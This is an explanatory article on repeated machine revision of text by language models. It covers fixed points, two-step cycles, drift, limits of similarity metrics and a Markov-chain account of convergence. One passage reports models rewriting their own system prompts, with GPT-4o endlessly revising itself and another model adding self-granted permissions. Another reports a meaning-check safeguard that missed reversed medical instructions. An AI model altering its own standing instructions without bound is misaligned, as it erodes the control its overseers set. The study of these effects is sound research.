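# Repeated Machine Revision of Text: Where It Converges and What It Loses

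## What is repeated machine revision, and how is it measured?

Repeated machine revision is the use of language models to rewrite a text, then rewrite the result, for any number of rounds. A *pass* is one application of a model to a text, with a given instruction and settings. A *chain* is a series of passes in which each output becomes the next input. People create chains deliberately when they ask a chatbot to polish an abstract and then polish it again, and accidentally when one person's assistant revises a text that another's has already revised. A chain may reach a version that further passes do not change, alternate between a few versions, or keep moving away from the original. Along the way, the text can lose facts, fine detail and the original writer's style.

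Psychologists studied how text changes as it passes from person to person long before language models existed. In *Remembering* (1932), the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett described a method he called serial reproduction, which resembles the children's game of telephone. One participant read a passage, such as a Native American folk tale or an account of a sporting event, and reproduced it from memory. The next participant read only that reproduction and did the same, and so on. The passages lost detail along the way, and what people retained depended on what they already knew. Unlike Bartlett's participants, a model has the whole previous version available while it writes, so ordinary forgetting cannot explain what a chain of models loses.

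### What happens in one pass

A language model is a program that predicts text. For revision, its input, or *prompt*, is an instruction plus the text to revise. The program splits the prompt into *tokens*, such as common words, pieces of rarer words, digits and punctuation marks. It then scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position, picks one, appends it, and repeats until it reaches an end marker. So even if the instruction is to fix one comma, the model normally writes out the whole text again, copying any unchanged sentences token by token.

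The rule for picking the token is the *decoding* method. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called *temperature* controls how much chance enters. If $z_w$ is the model's score for token $w$, its probability at temperature $\tau$ is

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w/\tau}}{\sum_v e^{z_v/\tau}}$$

Suppose the model is choosing only between "begin" and "start", and "begin" scores one point higher. The model writes "begin" 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches 0, the share approaches 100%, which is greedy decoding. Many experiments also use top-p, a cut-off that discards the least probable tokens before the model samples one.

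On commercial services, greedy decoding often gives different outputs for the same input, though in principle the output should always be the same. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering post by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this to server load. A server processes many users' requests together, the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding makes the sum depend on that order. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. The effect is visible in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-5.5 polished 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times in succession at temperature 0. Every abstract came back unchanged from at least one pass. A deterministic model would have left it unchanged on every later pass, but 4 of the 50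 changed again on the tenth.

### Kinds of chain

Single passes of machine revision are very common. A working paper by OpenAI's economic research team and the Harvard economist David Deming lists writing among the three main uses of ChatGPT, according to Gizmodo. United Nations University's summary of the findings says that two-thirds of writing tasks change text the user supplied, through editing, critique or translation. These figures count individual requests, so they don't measure how often the same text is revised repeatedly, but any of these requests could be one step in a series of revisions.

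*Paraphrasing* means putting a text into other words while keeping its meaning. Students use it to reword sources, and engineers use it to produce more training examples. *Polishing* means improving a text, such as an email or a paper before it is sent. An instruction to paraphrase requires a change on every pass, so a chain cannot stop as long as the model follows it. A polishing instruction can allow the chain to stop by letting the model leave the text unchanged. The prompt that Wu and colleagues used, for example, tells the model to keep a sentence that is already optimal and to avoid needless synonyms.

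*Round-trip translation* takes a text into another language and back, as happens when colleagues who share no language work on one document. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) repeated this for 100 passes, using six bridge languages. One news item reported that a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell from his vehicle on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. In the version produced by a small Llama model after ten passes through Thai, a bus received a fine of $50,000. After a hundred passes, a small car received $50,000 in compensation.

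Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, call paraphrasing and translation invertible. If B is a fair paraphrase of A, then A is a fair paraphrase of B. The same holds, more loosely, for other *reversible edits* they tried, such as clarification and rewriting informal text in a formal style. *Summaries of summaries* are not reversible, because each summary leaves out material that a later pass cannot recover from it. Examples include minutes that feed a weekly report that feeds a quarterly one, and the working record of an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks with software tools) when the agent repeatedly replaces its history with a shorter account.

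### What the model has in front of it, and whether the model changes

In most experiments the model receives only the instruction and the latest version of the text. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) define their chains this way in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*. "Markovian" is the mathematical term for a process whose next state depends only on its present one. Once such a chain loses a fact, such as the pound sign in the lorry story, the model can restore it in a later pass only by guessing.

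A model with access to the original can check each draft against it, so losses measured in a chain without the original do not necessarily apply to one that has it. Ordinary use includes both kinds of chain. Someone who asks for repeated revisions in one conversation usually leaves the first draft available to the model, at least until the conversation grows too long, while someone who pastes the latest version into a new window removes it. Other chains fall between the two. Wu and colleagues supplied the paper's unaltered title on every pass, and Wang and colleagues tried a chain in which the model also received the version before the current one.

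The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same throughout all of these chains, and revising one text does not affect how the model revises another. Training a new model on rewritten text does change the weights, which can affect everything the new model writes. The loss of rare content over successive rounds of such training is called *model collapse*. Geng and colleagues stress that the two mechanisms are separate, and point out that repeated rewriting by an unchanged model can raise or lower the variety of sentences.

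### Step change, distance from the original, likeness between authors

A text's "convergence" can refer to any of three quantities that move independently. In the definitions below, $V_0$ is the original, $V_t$ is the version after $t$ passes, and $d$ measures the distance between two texts. The *step change*, $d(V_{t-1}, V_t)$, is how much the latest pass altered the text. The *distance from the original* is $d(V_0, V_t)$, and *drift* is growth in that distance. *Likeness between authors* requires several chains, each starting from a different person's text, and is measured by comparing the average distance between all pairs of texts before revision and after $t$ passes. If the average has fallen, the texts have become more alike, which is called *homogenisation*.

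The commonest choice for $d$ is normalised edit distance. Count the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other, then divide by the length of the longer text:

$$d(A,B) = \frac{\text{edits}(A,B)}{\max(|A|,|B|)}$$

Identical texts score 0, and texts with nothing in common score 1. For example, one of Geng and colleagues' chains includes the pair "We begin with a prologue." and "We start with a prologue." The words "begin" and "start" share no letters, so changing one to the other takes five substitutions. Each sentence has 25 characters, counting spaces and the full stop, so the distance is 5/25, or 0.20.

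Another of their chains shows that the step change can be zero while the text still differs from the original. The opening sentence was "Elizabeth reads through Darcy's letter with a mixture of emotions." After one trip through French it read "Elizabeth read Darcy's letter with a mix of emotions." That is 13 deletions from a sentence of 66 characters, again a distance of 0.20. The next nine passes returned exactly the same English, so the step change was zero on each, but the distance from the original stayed at 0.20, ten times the level below which Wu and colleagues treat a pass as having changed almost nothing. On pass 11 "mixture" came back, but the present tense and "through" did not.

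If a model replaced every input with the same stock paragraph, the step change would be zero from the second pass on, even though the text would be very far from the original and all authors' texts would be identical. In the prologue chain, by contrast, a Qwen model under greedy decoding swapped "begin" for "start" and back again, so the step change never fell below 0.20 even though every second version matched the original exactly. To measure cycles like this, Wang and colleagues compare each version with the one two passes earlier, average the edit distances, and subtract the result from 1. A perfect alternation scores 1, but so does a text that has stopped changing, so this score has to be read alongside the step change.

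### What each measure misses

Edit distance measures changes in spelling, not meaning. "We end with a prologue." is four edits from "We begin with a prologue.", a distance of 0.16, so the contradiction counts as closer to the original than the synonym does. Thresholds based on edit distance have the same problem. Wu and colleagues say that a text has reached a *soft fixed point* when two passes in a row each change it by less than 0.02 in edit distance and less than 3% in word count. In an abstract of 1,200 characters, that allows up to 23 edits per pass, and inserting "not" with its space takes only four. They acknowledge that such measures do not establish that the science is still correct.

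Measures that count shared words or word sequences, such as BLEU and ROUGE, have the opposite weakness of giving low scores to good paraphrases. Embedding similarity is meant to compare meaning rather than wording. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and the model is trained to give similar lists to texts with related meanings. Two embeddings are usually compared by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

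$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

In practice, similarity scores still depend mostly on wording. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited a safeguard meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. It flagged rewrites with a cosine similarity below 0.60. When an instruction to withhold a study drug from certain patients was changed to an instruction to administer it, the pair scored 0.96, and the safeguard caught none of 56 such changes of meaning. It did worst on "must" softened to "should" and on altered quantities, both easy mistakes for a reviser to make. The test sets were small and came from one project. The fault is also not universal. When Frias matched reversals and paraphrases for shared wording, the two best embedding models ranked a paraphrase above a reversal in 79 to 90% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%.

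Medical phrases show the same spread between models. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) reports cosine similarities of 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96 between "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" on three embedding models. Training an embedding specifically to respond to facts has helped only partly so far. The model in *Focus On Facts* (2026) moved nearly all comparisons in the right direction, but it scored the factually faithful text above a similarly worded false one only 29% of the time.

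*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) introduced a metric of the same name to evaluate machine translation. Each token gets an embedding that depends on its context. For every token in the reference text, the program finds the most similar token in the new text, and the average of those similarities is the recall $R$. Doing the same from the new text to the reference gives the precision $P$, and the reported score is usually $F = 2PR/(P+R)$. The score tracks human ratings of translations well but handles numbers badly. *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that a 2% revenue increase and a 20% one score 0.97 against each other. Within a single sentence, the score usually ranked a small alteration of a number above a large one. Across different sentences, under finer-grained alterations, its rankings were right 48% of the time, which is no better than chance. BERTScore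 also handles negation badly, as the studies reviewed in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) had already shown. Raw scores bunch near the top of the scale, so 0.97 indicates less similarity than it seems to. Zhang and colleagues suggest rescaling against the average score $b$ for unrelated sentences, as $(F-b)/(1-b)$. If $b$ were 0.85, a raw 0.97 would become 0.80.

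FActScore deals with content directly. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split a text into *atomic facts*, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and check each against a trusted source. The score is the share that the source supports:

$$f(y) = \frac{\text{facts in } y \text{ that the source supports}}{\text{all facts in } y}$$

Min and colleagues designed the score for biographies checked against Wikipedia. Mohamed and colleagues adapted it to chains by using the original text as the trusted source and having a *model judge*, a language model that scores or compares texts, do the checking. The score doesn't penalize omissions. If an original contains ten facts, a rewrite that keeps only three, all correctly, scores 3/3, while one that keeps nine and garbles the tenth scores 9/10. Min and colleagues state that they measure precision and not recall. Catching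 omissions also requires the reverse check, which splits the original into facts and counts how many the later version still states. The score also gives every fact equal weight, so in the lorry story the bend counts as much as the fine.

The simplest measure is the number of distinct strings a chain produces in, say, 50 passes. A low count suggests a fixed point or a short cycle. But the count ignores how much the strings differ, so "mix" and "mixture" count as two outputs, just as a true sentence and a false one do. The count also depends on whether the unit is a paragraph or a sentence. When Geng and colleagues repeatedly rewrote whole paragraphs, the same paragraph seldom recurred word for word, but single sentences did, and "Hooray for best friends!" remained unchanged through all 50 passes.

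## Does a text stop changing when it is rewritten again and again?

A text often stops changing after repeated rewriting, depending on what the instruction allows and how random the word choice is. Most series of polishing passes soon reach a *fixed point*, a text that another pass returns unchanged. Repeated paraphrases tend to alternate between two versions. With random sampling, many series of rewrites still produce new sentences after hundreds of passes, though more and more slowly.

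### One sentence, five chains

Geng and colleagues took the opening sentences of 450 documents, a mixture of book summaries, film scripts and BBC news stories, and had four language models rephrase each one 50 times. Three were small open models with seven or eight billion parameters, and the fourth was GPT-4o-mini. Each model did the job once under greedy decoding and once with sampling at temperature 0.7. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o-mini translated sentences into another language and back. The sentence "We begin with a prologue." fared very differently from one set-up to the next:

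| Task and decoding | Model | What happened to "We begin with a prologue." |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing, greedy | Qwen2.5-7B | "begin" and "start" alternated |
| Rephrasing, greedy | Llama-3.1-8B | "The story commences with a prologue." alternated with "The narrative begins with a prologue." |
| Rephrasing, sampling | Qwen2.5-7B | "begin" and "start" still alternated |
| Rephrasing, sampling | Llama-3.1-8B | The sentence grew from 5 words to 36 |
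| Translation to French and back, sampling | GPT-4o-mini | The sentence came back unchanged |

Llama's greedy chain settled as firmly as Qwen's, but it never returned to the original text. The first pass removed the word "we", which was replaced by "a story" or "a narrative".

With sampling, the same Llama model padded the sentence. By pass 10 the prologue "sets the scene and lays the groundwork", by pass 30 it provided "a solid foundation", and by pass 40 later events could unfold "in a logical and cohesive manner". None of this was in the original. The prompt may have contributed, since it required the model to rephrase "without losing any context" but didn't forbid additions. Once a phrase has been added, the next pass can't distinguish it from the original content, so the instruction to keep context applies to it too. The growth did slow, with the sentence at 35 words by pass 40 and 36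 by pass 50.

Greedy chains typically fell into a fixed point or a short cycle after a few passes, while sampled chains produced far more distinct sentences. To check whether 50 passes were too few, Geng and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini with sampling for 500. Chains that started from a book summary produced an average of 24 distinct sentences in the first 50 passes, then about 9 new ones per 50 passes, for a total of 106. Between passes 451 and 500, 66% to 76% of chains, depending on the collection, still produced at least one sentence new to that chain, and only 5% to 11% had narrowed to three sentences or fewer. Some of these changes are trivial, because the count treats a moved comma as a new sentence.

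In the paragraph-length chains, GPT-4o-mini rewrote 450 texts, again with sampling. Single sentences recurred, but whole paragraphs seldom did. Fifty passes produced between 20 and 27 distinct sentences for every sentence in the original, yet "Suddenly, the ghost appears." appeared 41 times in its 50-pass run, and "Cunegonde resists the advances of both men." appeared 32 times. Much of the difference between sentences and paragraphs arises because a paragraph repeats only when all its sentences do. If each of eight sentences independently had a 50% chance of matching an earlier version, the whole paragraph would match that version once in 256 tries on average. Exact repetition is therefore a poor test of whether anything longer than a sentence or two has settled, since a document can keep changing after many of its sentences have stabilized.

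### Two versions taking turns

A looser test is to ask whether a version *resembles* an earlier one. Wang and colleagues took this approach with 1,000 English sentences and 300 paragraphs, which eight models paraphrased 15 times in succession. The models were Mistral-7B, two sizes of Llama 3, three of Qwen2.5, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. Four of them also paraphrased 400 Chinese sentences. Written out, their score for a two-step cycle is

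$$S = 1 - \frac{1}{M-2}\sum_{i=3}^{M} d(V_i, V_{i-2})$$

where $M$ is the number of passes and $d$, as before, is the normalised edit distance. With 15 passes there are 13 comparisons, the first of them between versions 3 and 1. The original never enters the sum, so a chain can score highly after moving a long way from where it began.

On English sentences, Llama-3-70B scored 0.60, Mistral-7B 0.71, Llama-3-8B 0.72, GPT-4o 0.81, GPT-4o-mini 0.83 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. At 0.86, versions two passes apart differ by 14% on average, and at 0.60 they differ by 40%, so the lowest-scoring chains cycle only loosely. In a typical cycle, the text alternates between two versions, each of which changes slightly over time. For example, in GPT-4o-mini's rewrites of a sentence about the US Senate filibuster, the filibuster "serves as a safeguard to prevent" something on pass 7, "acts as a protection to stop"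 it on pass 8, and is a safeguard again on pass 9. But pass 8 also added "simple" to "a majority of 51 senators", and pass 9 kept the added word.

A text that has stopped changing also scores highly, so the grids in which Wang and colleagues compare every pair of versions are better evidence for a cycle. Odd-numbered versions resemble each other, as do even-numbered ones, but the two groups differ. Wang and colleagues also report a distance of 0.68 between a text and its direct paraphrase, far more than between versions two steps apart, which again suggests a cycle.

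They also report two-step cycles for other tasks on paragraphs, with scores of 0.86 for polishing, 0.83 for simplifying, 0.87 for translation and 0.65 for switching between formal and informal style. In the last two tasks, alternation is built into the design, because every other version in the translation task is in Chinese and the instruction in the style task itself alternates. The translation score of 0.87 means that each English version closely resembles the previous English version, so the English versions taken alone are close to a fixed point.

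*Cyclic linguistic attractors?*, an April 2026 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, describes a student's observation that a fragment of music stopped changing after a few conversions between baroque and pop style. The post tries the same thing with language, translating two sentences of a CNN story back and forth between English and French in Google Translate. In the original, President Trump "has fired" his attorney general. After one round trip he "has dismissed" her "from her position", after two he "has relieved" her "of her duties", and the third trip changed nothing. One reader objected that news is an easy case because journalists use stock phrases that have standard equivalents in many languages. That seems right, and two sentences are very little evidence. The larger comparison by Geng and colleagues agrees with the post in one respect, since Google Translate varied its wording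 much less over repeated round trips than GPT-4o-mini did with sampling. Google's service returns nearly the same output every time for the same input, which leaves little room for variation in repeated translations.

### Attempts to break the cycle

The paraphrasing cycle was hard to disrupt. Wang and colleagues tried picking one of four differently worded prompts at random on each pass, and then rotating between four models, but the alternation continued in both cases. It also continued when they raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1.5, although successive versions differed more. Above 1.5, the output became nonsense. A longer prompt that required varied vocabulary and sentence structure weakened the cycle more, lowering GPT-4o-mini's score on paragraphs from 0.80 to 0.67.

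They also deliberately altered 5% of the text after every pass. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score only slightly, from 0.77 for unaltered text to 0.73. Random insertions and deletions lowered it to 0.66, and swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. Some of that drop may come from the alterations themselves, since random edits to two versions make them less alike whatever the model does next. Even so, a score above 0.6 means the model was undoing or ignoring much of the disruption.

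The easiest way to weaken the cycle was to change how the experiment chose its next version. In the standard set-up, the model generated ten candidate paraphrases on each pass, and the most probable one became the input to the next pass. Choosing a candidate at random weakened the cycle. Choosing the least probable one weakened it further, but those texts strayed more from the original meaning, so Wang and colleagues recommend the random choice.

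Wang and colleagues found that cycles persist despite added randomness, while Geng and colleagues found that sampling delays or prevents repetition. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Wang and colleagues always continue from the most probable of ten candidates, which is much closer to greedy decoding than their temperature of 0.6 suggests. They also count a version as a near-return even if a fifth of its characters have changed, whereas Geng and colleagues require an exact match. The same chain can therefore meet the looser criterion on every pass and fail the stricter one for hundreds of passes. When Geng and colleagues alternated prompts, or alternated GPT-4o-mini with the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash, they got more distinct sentences but still some exact repeats, which is consistent with both papers' findings.

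### Polishing, where the edits shrink

The clearest cases of a text settling are 50 abstracts from ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, that Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 polish. They did one run of ten passes at temperature 0 and another at the service's default temperature, both with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off.

| | Default temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
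| Abstracts that came back unchanged at least once | 94% | 100% |
| Average passes to an exact fixed point | 4.66 | 2.60 |
| Abstracts that reached a soft fixed point | 100% | 100% |
| Average passes to a soft fixed point | 2.42 | 1.38 |
| Abstracts unchanged by the tenth pass | 56% | 92% |
| Average step change on the tenth pass | 0.0055 | 0.0003 |

The 94% and the 56% in the first column describe the same abstracts. At the default temperature, nearly every abstract came through at least one pass unchanged, but many of them changed again later. An "exact fixed point" in this condition therefore means only that the model returned the text unchanged once. Because the model samples its output anew on each pass, the next pass can still change the text.

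For the default temperature, Wu and colleagues fitted a curve to the average step change:

$$\Delta_t \approx 0.0585\,e^{-0.923t} + 0.0070$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the share of the text that a pass alters, with $t = 0$ for the first pass. The second term is a constant 0.7%, so the curve never reaches zero. The first term shrinks with each pass to about 40% of its previous value, since $e^{-0.923}$ is about 0.40. For an abstract of 1,200 characters, the curve gives about 79 character edits on the first pass, 36 on the second and 19 on the third, levelling off at around 8 per pass.

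The curve explains 99% of the variation in the averages, but a close fit is easy to get with three adjustable parameters and only ten points, all on a falling line. Wu and colleagues themselves warn against reading the curve as a law. The late edits are also uneven. If 56% of abstracts didn't change at all on the tenth pass, the rest must have changed by about 1.25% on average, or some 15 character edits in a 1,200-character abstract. The floor is also consistent with either a text that fluctuates around one version or a text that drifts steadily away from it. Edits of 0.7% per pass could replace much of an abstract over a hundred passes if they all went in one direction, and ten passes are too few to rule that out.

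To test whether the abstracts settled quickly because their authors had already run them through a language model, Wu and colleagues polished 15 abstracts from ICML 2020, before chatbots were in common use, at temperature 0. These also settled quickly, reaching a fixed point after 3.0 passes on average instead of 2.6, so prior polishing cannot explain the settling. The first pass changed slightly more of the text, 7.6% against 5.9%, and prior polishing may explain these small differences.

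They propose ending the chain once it reaches a soft fixed point. In polishing, this would save many pointless passes. But the rule misses small edits that change the meaning, and it never triggers on a chain that alternates between two quite different versions. Qwen, for example, would keep swapping "begin" and "start" indefinitely. Comparing each version with each of the previous two would catch that case.

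To check whether the abstracts had converged on good versions, Wu and colleagues asked Gemini 3.5 Flash to compare three versions of ten abstracts from the temperature-0 runs, scoring each from 1 to 5. Average clarity rose from 4.0 in the original to 4.7 after one pass and 5.0 after ten. Conciseness rose from 3.9 to 4.2 to 5.0, and scientific style from 3.5 to 4.1 to 5.0. Gemini gave every version full marks for technical fidelity and chose the tenth version as the best for all ten abstracts. The score for unnecessary changes rose slightly, from 1.0 to 1.6.

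This evidence is weak because it comes from ten abstracts and one model judge, with no human expert to check the style or the science. An average of 5.0 means that all ten abstracts got the top mark, so the scale could not show differences between them. The full marks for fidelity would be more reassuring if the test had included a few abstracts with deliberate errors, to check that the judge could spot them. Other experiments have used better checks to test the separate question of whether further revision improves a text.

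### What the instruction permits

The simplest explanation for the difference between paraphrasing and polishing is that the instructions differ. A model told to paraphrase must change the text every time, so it cannot settle on one version, and the shortest possible loop alternates between two. Wu and colleagues' polishing prompt, however, allows the model to leave the text unchanged.

One of the experiments by Wang and colleagues fits this account. They showed the model both the current version and the one before it, and required a paraphrase that differed from both. This ruled out two-step cycles, so the shortest possible cycle had three steps, and the chains did fall into three-step cycles. The size of the edits also fits. Even the first polishing pass changed only about 6% of an abstract, whereas a direct paraphrase is at a distance of 0.68 from its source.

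Models do not always fully follow an instruction to rephrase. In Geng and colleagues' paragraphs, some short sentences survived pass after pass despite that instruction. A model can rephrase a paragraph as a whole while copying a sentence like "Suddenly, the ghost appears." unchanged.

A bigger problem with comparing these studies is that they used different models. Wang and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier, Geng and colleagues relied mainly on small open models and GPT-4o-mini, and only Wu and colleagues used GPT-5.5. Newer models may be better at leaving a good sentence alone, whatever the prompt. Giving GPT-5.5 a bare instruction to paraphrase would be an easy way to test this, but none of the three studies did so. Wang and colleagues also report a two-step pattern when the older models were told only "Please polish the following text", without explicit permission to leave anything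 unchanged. That suggests the permission matters more than the word "polish", but the evidence is weak because their score of 0.86 would be just as high for a text that had nearly stopped changing.

Better evidence comes from a study of computer code that held the model constant and varied the instruction. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) had GPT-5.1 refactor 230 Java snippets five times in a row. Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does. With the general instruction "Refactor this code for improved readability", the snippets changed less with each pass, even when the researchers had first replaced all the names in them with meaningless ones. In the snippets with replaced names, the first pass left 31% of lines unchanged, and the next four left 65%, 80%, 87% and 90%. When the instruction asked specifically for meaningful names,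 the model kept renaming. Even in snippets whose names had not been replaced beforehand, about 20% of lines still had a name changed on late passes, and some names changed back and forth. An instruction that focused on comments had nearly all its effect on the first pass.

The model and the code were the same throughout, so the instruction must account for the difference. This is consistent with the paraphrasing result, since it is hard to meet a demand for better names without changing them. Peitek and colleagues call the prompt's influence slight because the rest of the code settled under all three instructions, which is a fair caution against attributing everything to the prompt. Geng and colleagues likewise found that switching between a long and a short rephrasing prompt mattered much less than switching between greedy decoding and sampling, though both of their prompts demanded a change.

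### When a model may stop and doesn't

A model that is allowed to stop revising does not always stop. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026) followed chains in which a model, under greedy decoding, repeatedly looked for bugs in a program and fixed them. The model could end a chain by answering that there were no bugs. Some chains ended that way, but others fell into cycles, including two-step cycles that alternated endlessly between a correct program and a broken one. The paper's hypothesis is that a model often has only one correct version of a program encoded in it, and so treats other correct versions as faulty. Some chains also stopped changing by accident. In one editing format, the model had to quote the passage it wanted to replace, and if it misquoted the passage, the edit failed and the program stayed the same, even though the model had not judged it correct.

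The most striking example of text failing to settle is in *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026), where models rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before any user message. Each of six models started with an empty prompt. In every round, the model drafted a new version, tried it in test conversations, and then either adopted it or declared the work finished. Each model did three runs with no goal, three in which it was asked to make itself happier, and three in which it was asked to create a better version of itself. Runs were normally limited to 20 rounds.

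Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared themselves finished in all nine of their runs, usually within a few rounds. Grok-4 did so in six, GPT-5.1 in four, Gemini-3 Pro in two, and GPT-4o, by far the oldest of the six, in one. Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 versions without the model declaring itself finished. The prompt stayed between 200 and 300 words long, but about 30% of its distinct words were new in a typical round. For example, between versions 49 and 50, a change GPT-4o described as a "remarkable evolution", all eight sections stayed in place while "Enhanced" became "Unbounded" and "Innovative" became "Pioneering".

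This is neither a fixed point nor a cycle, and the edits don't shrink as they do in the polished abstracts. Differences between the tasks probably matter. An abstract has claims and numbers that the polishing prompt protects, whereas a system prompt that began as a blank page has no original content to preserve. Asking for a "better version" also invites more change than asking for an edit. The goal made a difference too, since runs with no assigned goal finished 15 times out of 18, against 9 for happiness and 7 for improvement. GPT-5.1 finished every run without a goal and none of the happiness runs. But the instruction can't explain why both Claude models always stopped when asked for improvement and GPT-4o never did.

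Stroganov also checked whether GPT-4o's constant rewriting of the prompt affected its behaviour. For 20 of the changes, GPT-4o answered a test question once under the old prompt and once under the new one. GPT-4o also served as the judge, picking the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced it. In all 20 cases the verdict flipped when the two answers swapped places, so Stroganov counts all 20 as indistinguishable. That may be correct, but a judge that reverses its verdict every time the order changes is choosing by position and might have missed a real difference.

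Other models also failed to settle, each in a different way. In the improvement runs, Grok-4 eventually added one phrase at a time, such as "health literacy", to an otherwise stable list of values. GPT-5.1's happiness prompts grew from around 400 words to between 900 and 2,800, as the model kept adding permission for itself to feel glad or to relax. In one happiness run, Gemini-3 Pro gave itself a series of personas, including a Weaver, a Gardener and a Prism, and introduced each by criticizing the one before. The same few personas recurred every four or five versions, although most of the vocabulary changed each time. A measure based on edit distance would therefore show continual change in that run, even though a reader would soon notice the repetition.

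The models also differed in how often they rejected their own drafts. Claude Opus adopted 25 of its 88 drafts, while GPT-4o adopted 243 of 252. Rejecting a draft leaves the text as it was, which is the closest this experiment comes to a pass that changes nothing. Stroganov treats the link between rejecting more drafts and finishing more runs as only an association, and six models are too few to show much more. Gemini-3 Pro rejected 44% of its drafts but finished only two of nine runs.

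## Why do chains settle, and what decides where?

Chains settle because a model is more likely to move into some versions of a text than out of them. Where they settle depends largely on how closely the instruction makes the model follow its input. If the model has to stay close, chains from different originals tend to settle near different versions. If it has more freedom, the result depends more on its habits and less on the original. Those habits probably come from both the training data and later training on human preferences, but the evidence doesn't cleanly separate the two.

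### Two versions and the moves between them

In most of these experiments the model receives only the latest version of the text, so the mathematics of Markov chains applies. Each possible text is a *state*. For a fixed model, instruction and decoding method, every pair of states has a *transition probability*, the chance that one pass turns the first text into the second. A table of these probabilities has one row for each starting text, and each row adds up to 1 because a pass always returns something. Geng and colleagues use single sentences as the states.

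The full table would be astronomically large, but two versions are enough to show how it works. Suppose a pass turns version A into version B with probability 0.3, turns B into A with probability 0.1, and otherwise changes nothing. Over many passes, moves in the two directions have to balance, so the share of A times 0.3 must equal the share of B times 0.1. That gives

$$\text{share of } A = \frac{0.1}{0.3 + 0.1} = 25\%$$

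and 75% for B. These shares are the chain's *stationary distribution*, meaning that a further pass leaves them as they were. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, work through the same two-state case for languages that pass from one learner to the next, and also derive the speed. Each pass multiplies the distance from the stationary shares by one minus the two switching probabilities, here 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6. A chain that starts at A therefore has a 70% chance of being at A after one pass, 52% after two, 41% after three and 25.5% after ten.

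Other switching probabilities produce all the behaviours in the earlier experiments:

| A to B | B to A | Long-run share of A | Factor per pass | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 25% | 0.6 | Shares settle within a few passes |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 25% | 0.96 | Same shares, reached far more slowly |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 50% | −0.9 | Versions alternate, with occasional slips |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | −1 | Versions alternate forever |
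| 0 | 0 | Depends on the start | 1 | Both versions are fixed points |

The long-run shares depend only on the ratio of the two switching probabilities. A model that makes a tenth as many changes, as in the second row, ends with the same mix but takes about 17 passes, instead of one or two, to halve the remaining distance to it. Light editing therefore slows drift without changing its direction, as long as that ratio stays the same.

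A negative factor makes the chain overshoot. With both switching probabilities at 0.95, a chain that starts at A has a 5% chance of being at A after one pass, 90.5% after two and 14% after three. Occasionally the chain fails to switch, and these failures accumulate, so by pass ten the chance of being at A is down to 67%. With both probabilities at 1, the chain switches on every pass, as when Qwen swapped "begin" and "start" under greedy decoding.

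The text can keep changing after the shares settle. In the first row, 15% of passes still swap one version for the other at that point. The small edits that persisted when GPT-5.5 polished abstracts at its default temperature may be this kind of movement.

### One destination or many

With more than two versions, the structure to look for is a *recurrent class*, a set of texts that a chain never leaves once it enters and within which it can get from any text to any other. A fixed point is a recurrent class with one member, and a strict two-step cycle is a class with two. If the table has only one recurrent class and no strict alternation, every original leads to the same stationary distribution, and the final text retains no trace of where it began. If there are several classes, the original affects which one the chain enters. Polishing seems to have several classes, since the abstracts stopped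 at separate versions.

Sampling blurs this distinction. The temperature formula never gives a token zero probability, so any text can in principle turn into any other unless a cut-off such as top-p rules it out. Without a cut-off, a chain has no strict fixed points, only texts that it very rarely leaves. It could stay near one of them for thousands of passes and then move away.

Geng and colleagues tried to estimate transition tables from their 500-pass GPT-4o-mini chains. In each chain, they gave a separate state to every sentence that occurred at least five times, typically about ten, and lumped the rest into one state. They fitted the table to the first half of the chain and tested it on the second. It predicted moderately well how long a sentence would take to reappear, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.73 depending on the collection. But its stationary shares predicted the second half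 slightly worse than assuming that every sentence would stay as common as in the first half. They conclude that the chains had not reached a stationary state after 500 passes. But in the fitted tables, the distance from equilibrium is multiplied by about 0.6 to 0.7 with each pass, which would bring the chains to equilibrium within a few dozen passes, so lumping the rare sentences together probably hid the slower changes.

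The length of the starting sentence also matters. With sampling, GPT-4o-mini tended to produce more distinct versions in 50 passes when the starting sentence was longer. The correlation was 0.64 for book summaries but only 0.23 for film scripts. A longer sentence has more places to make a change, so the chain can reach more versions.

### Why a pass can't recover what is gone

Suppose half of all chains start at A and half at B, with the switching probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. Someone who sees only the current version and guesses the starting point as well as possible will be right 80% of the time after one pass, 68% after two and 54% after five. No later pass can raise that figure, however clever the model is. The general result is the *data-processing inequality*:

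$$I(V_0; V_{t+1}) \le I(V_0; V_t)$$
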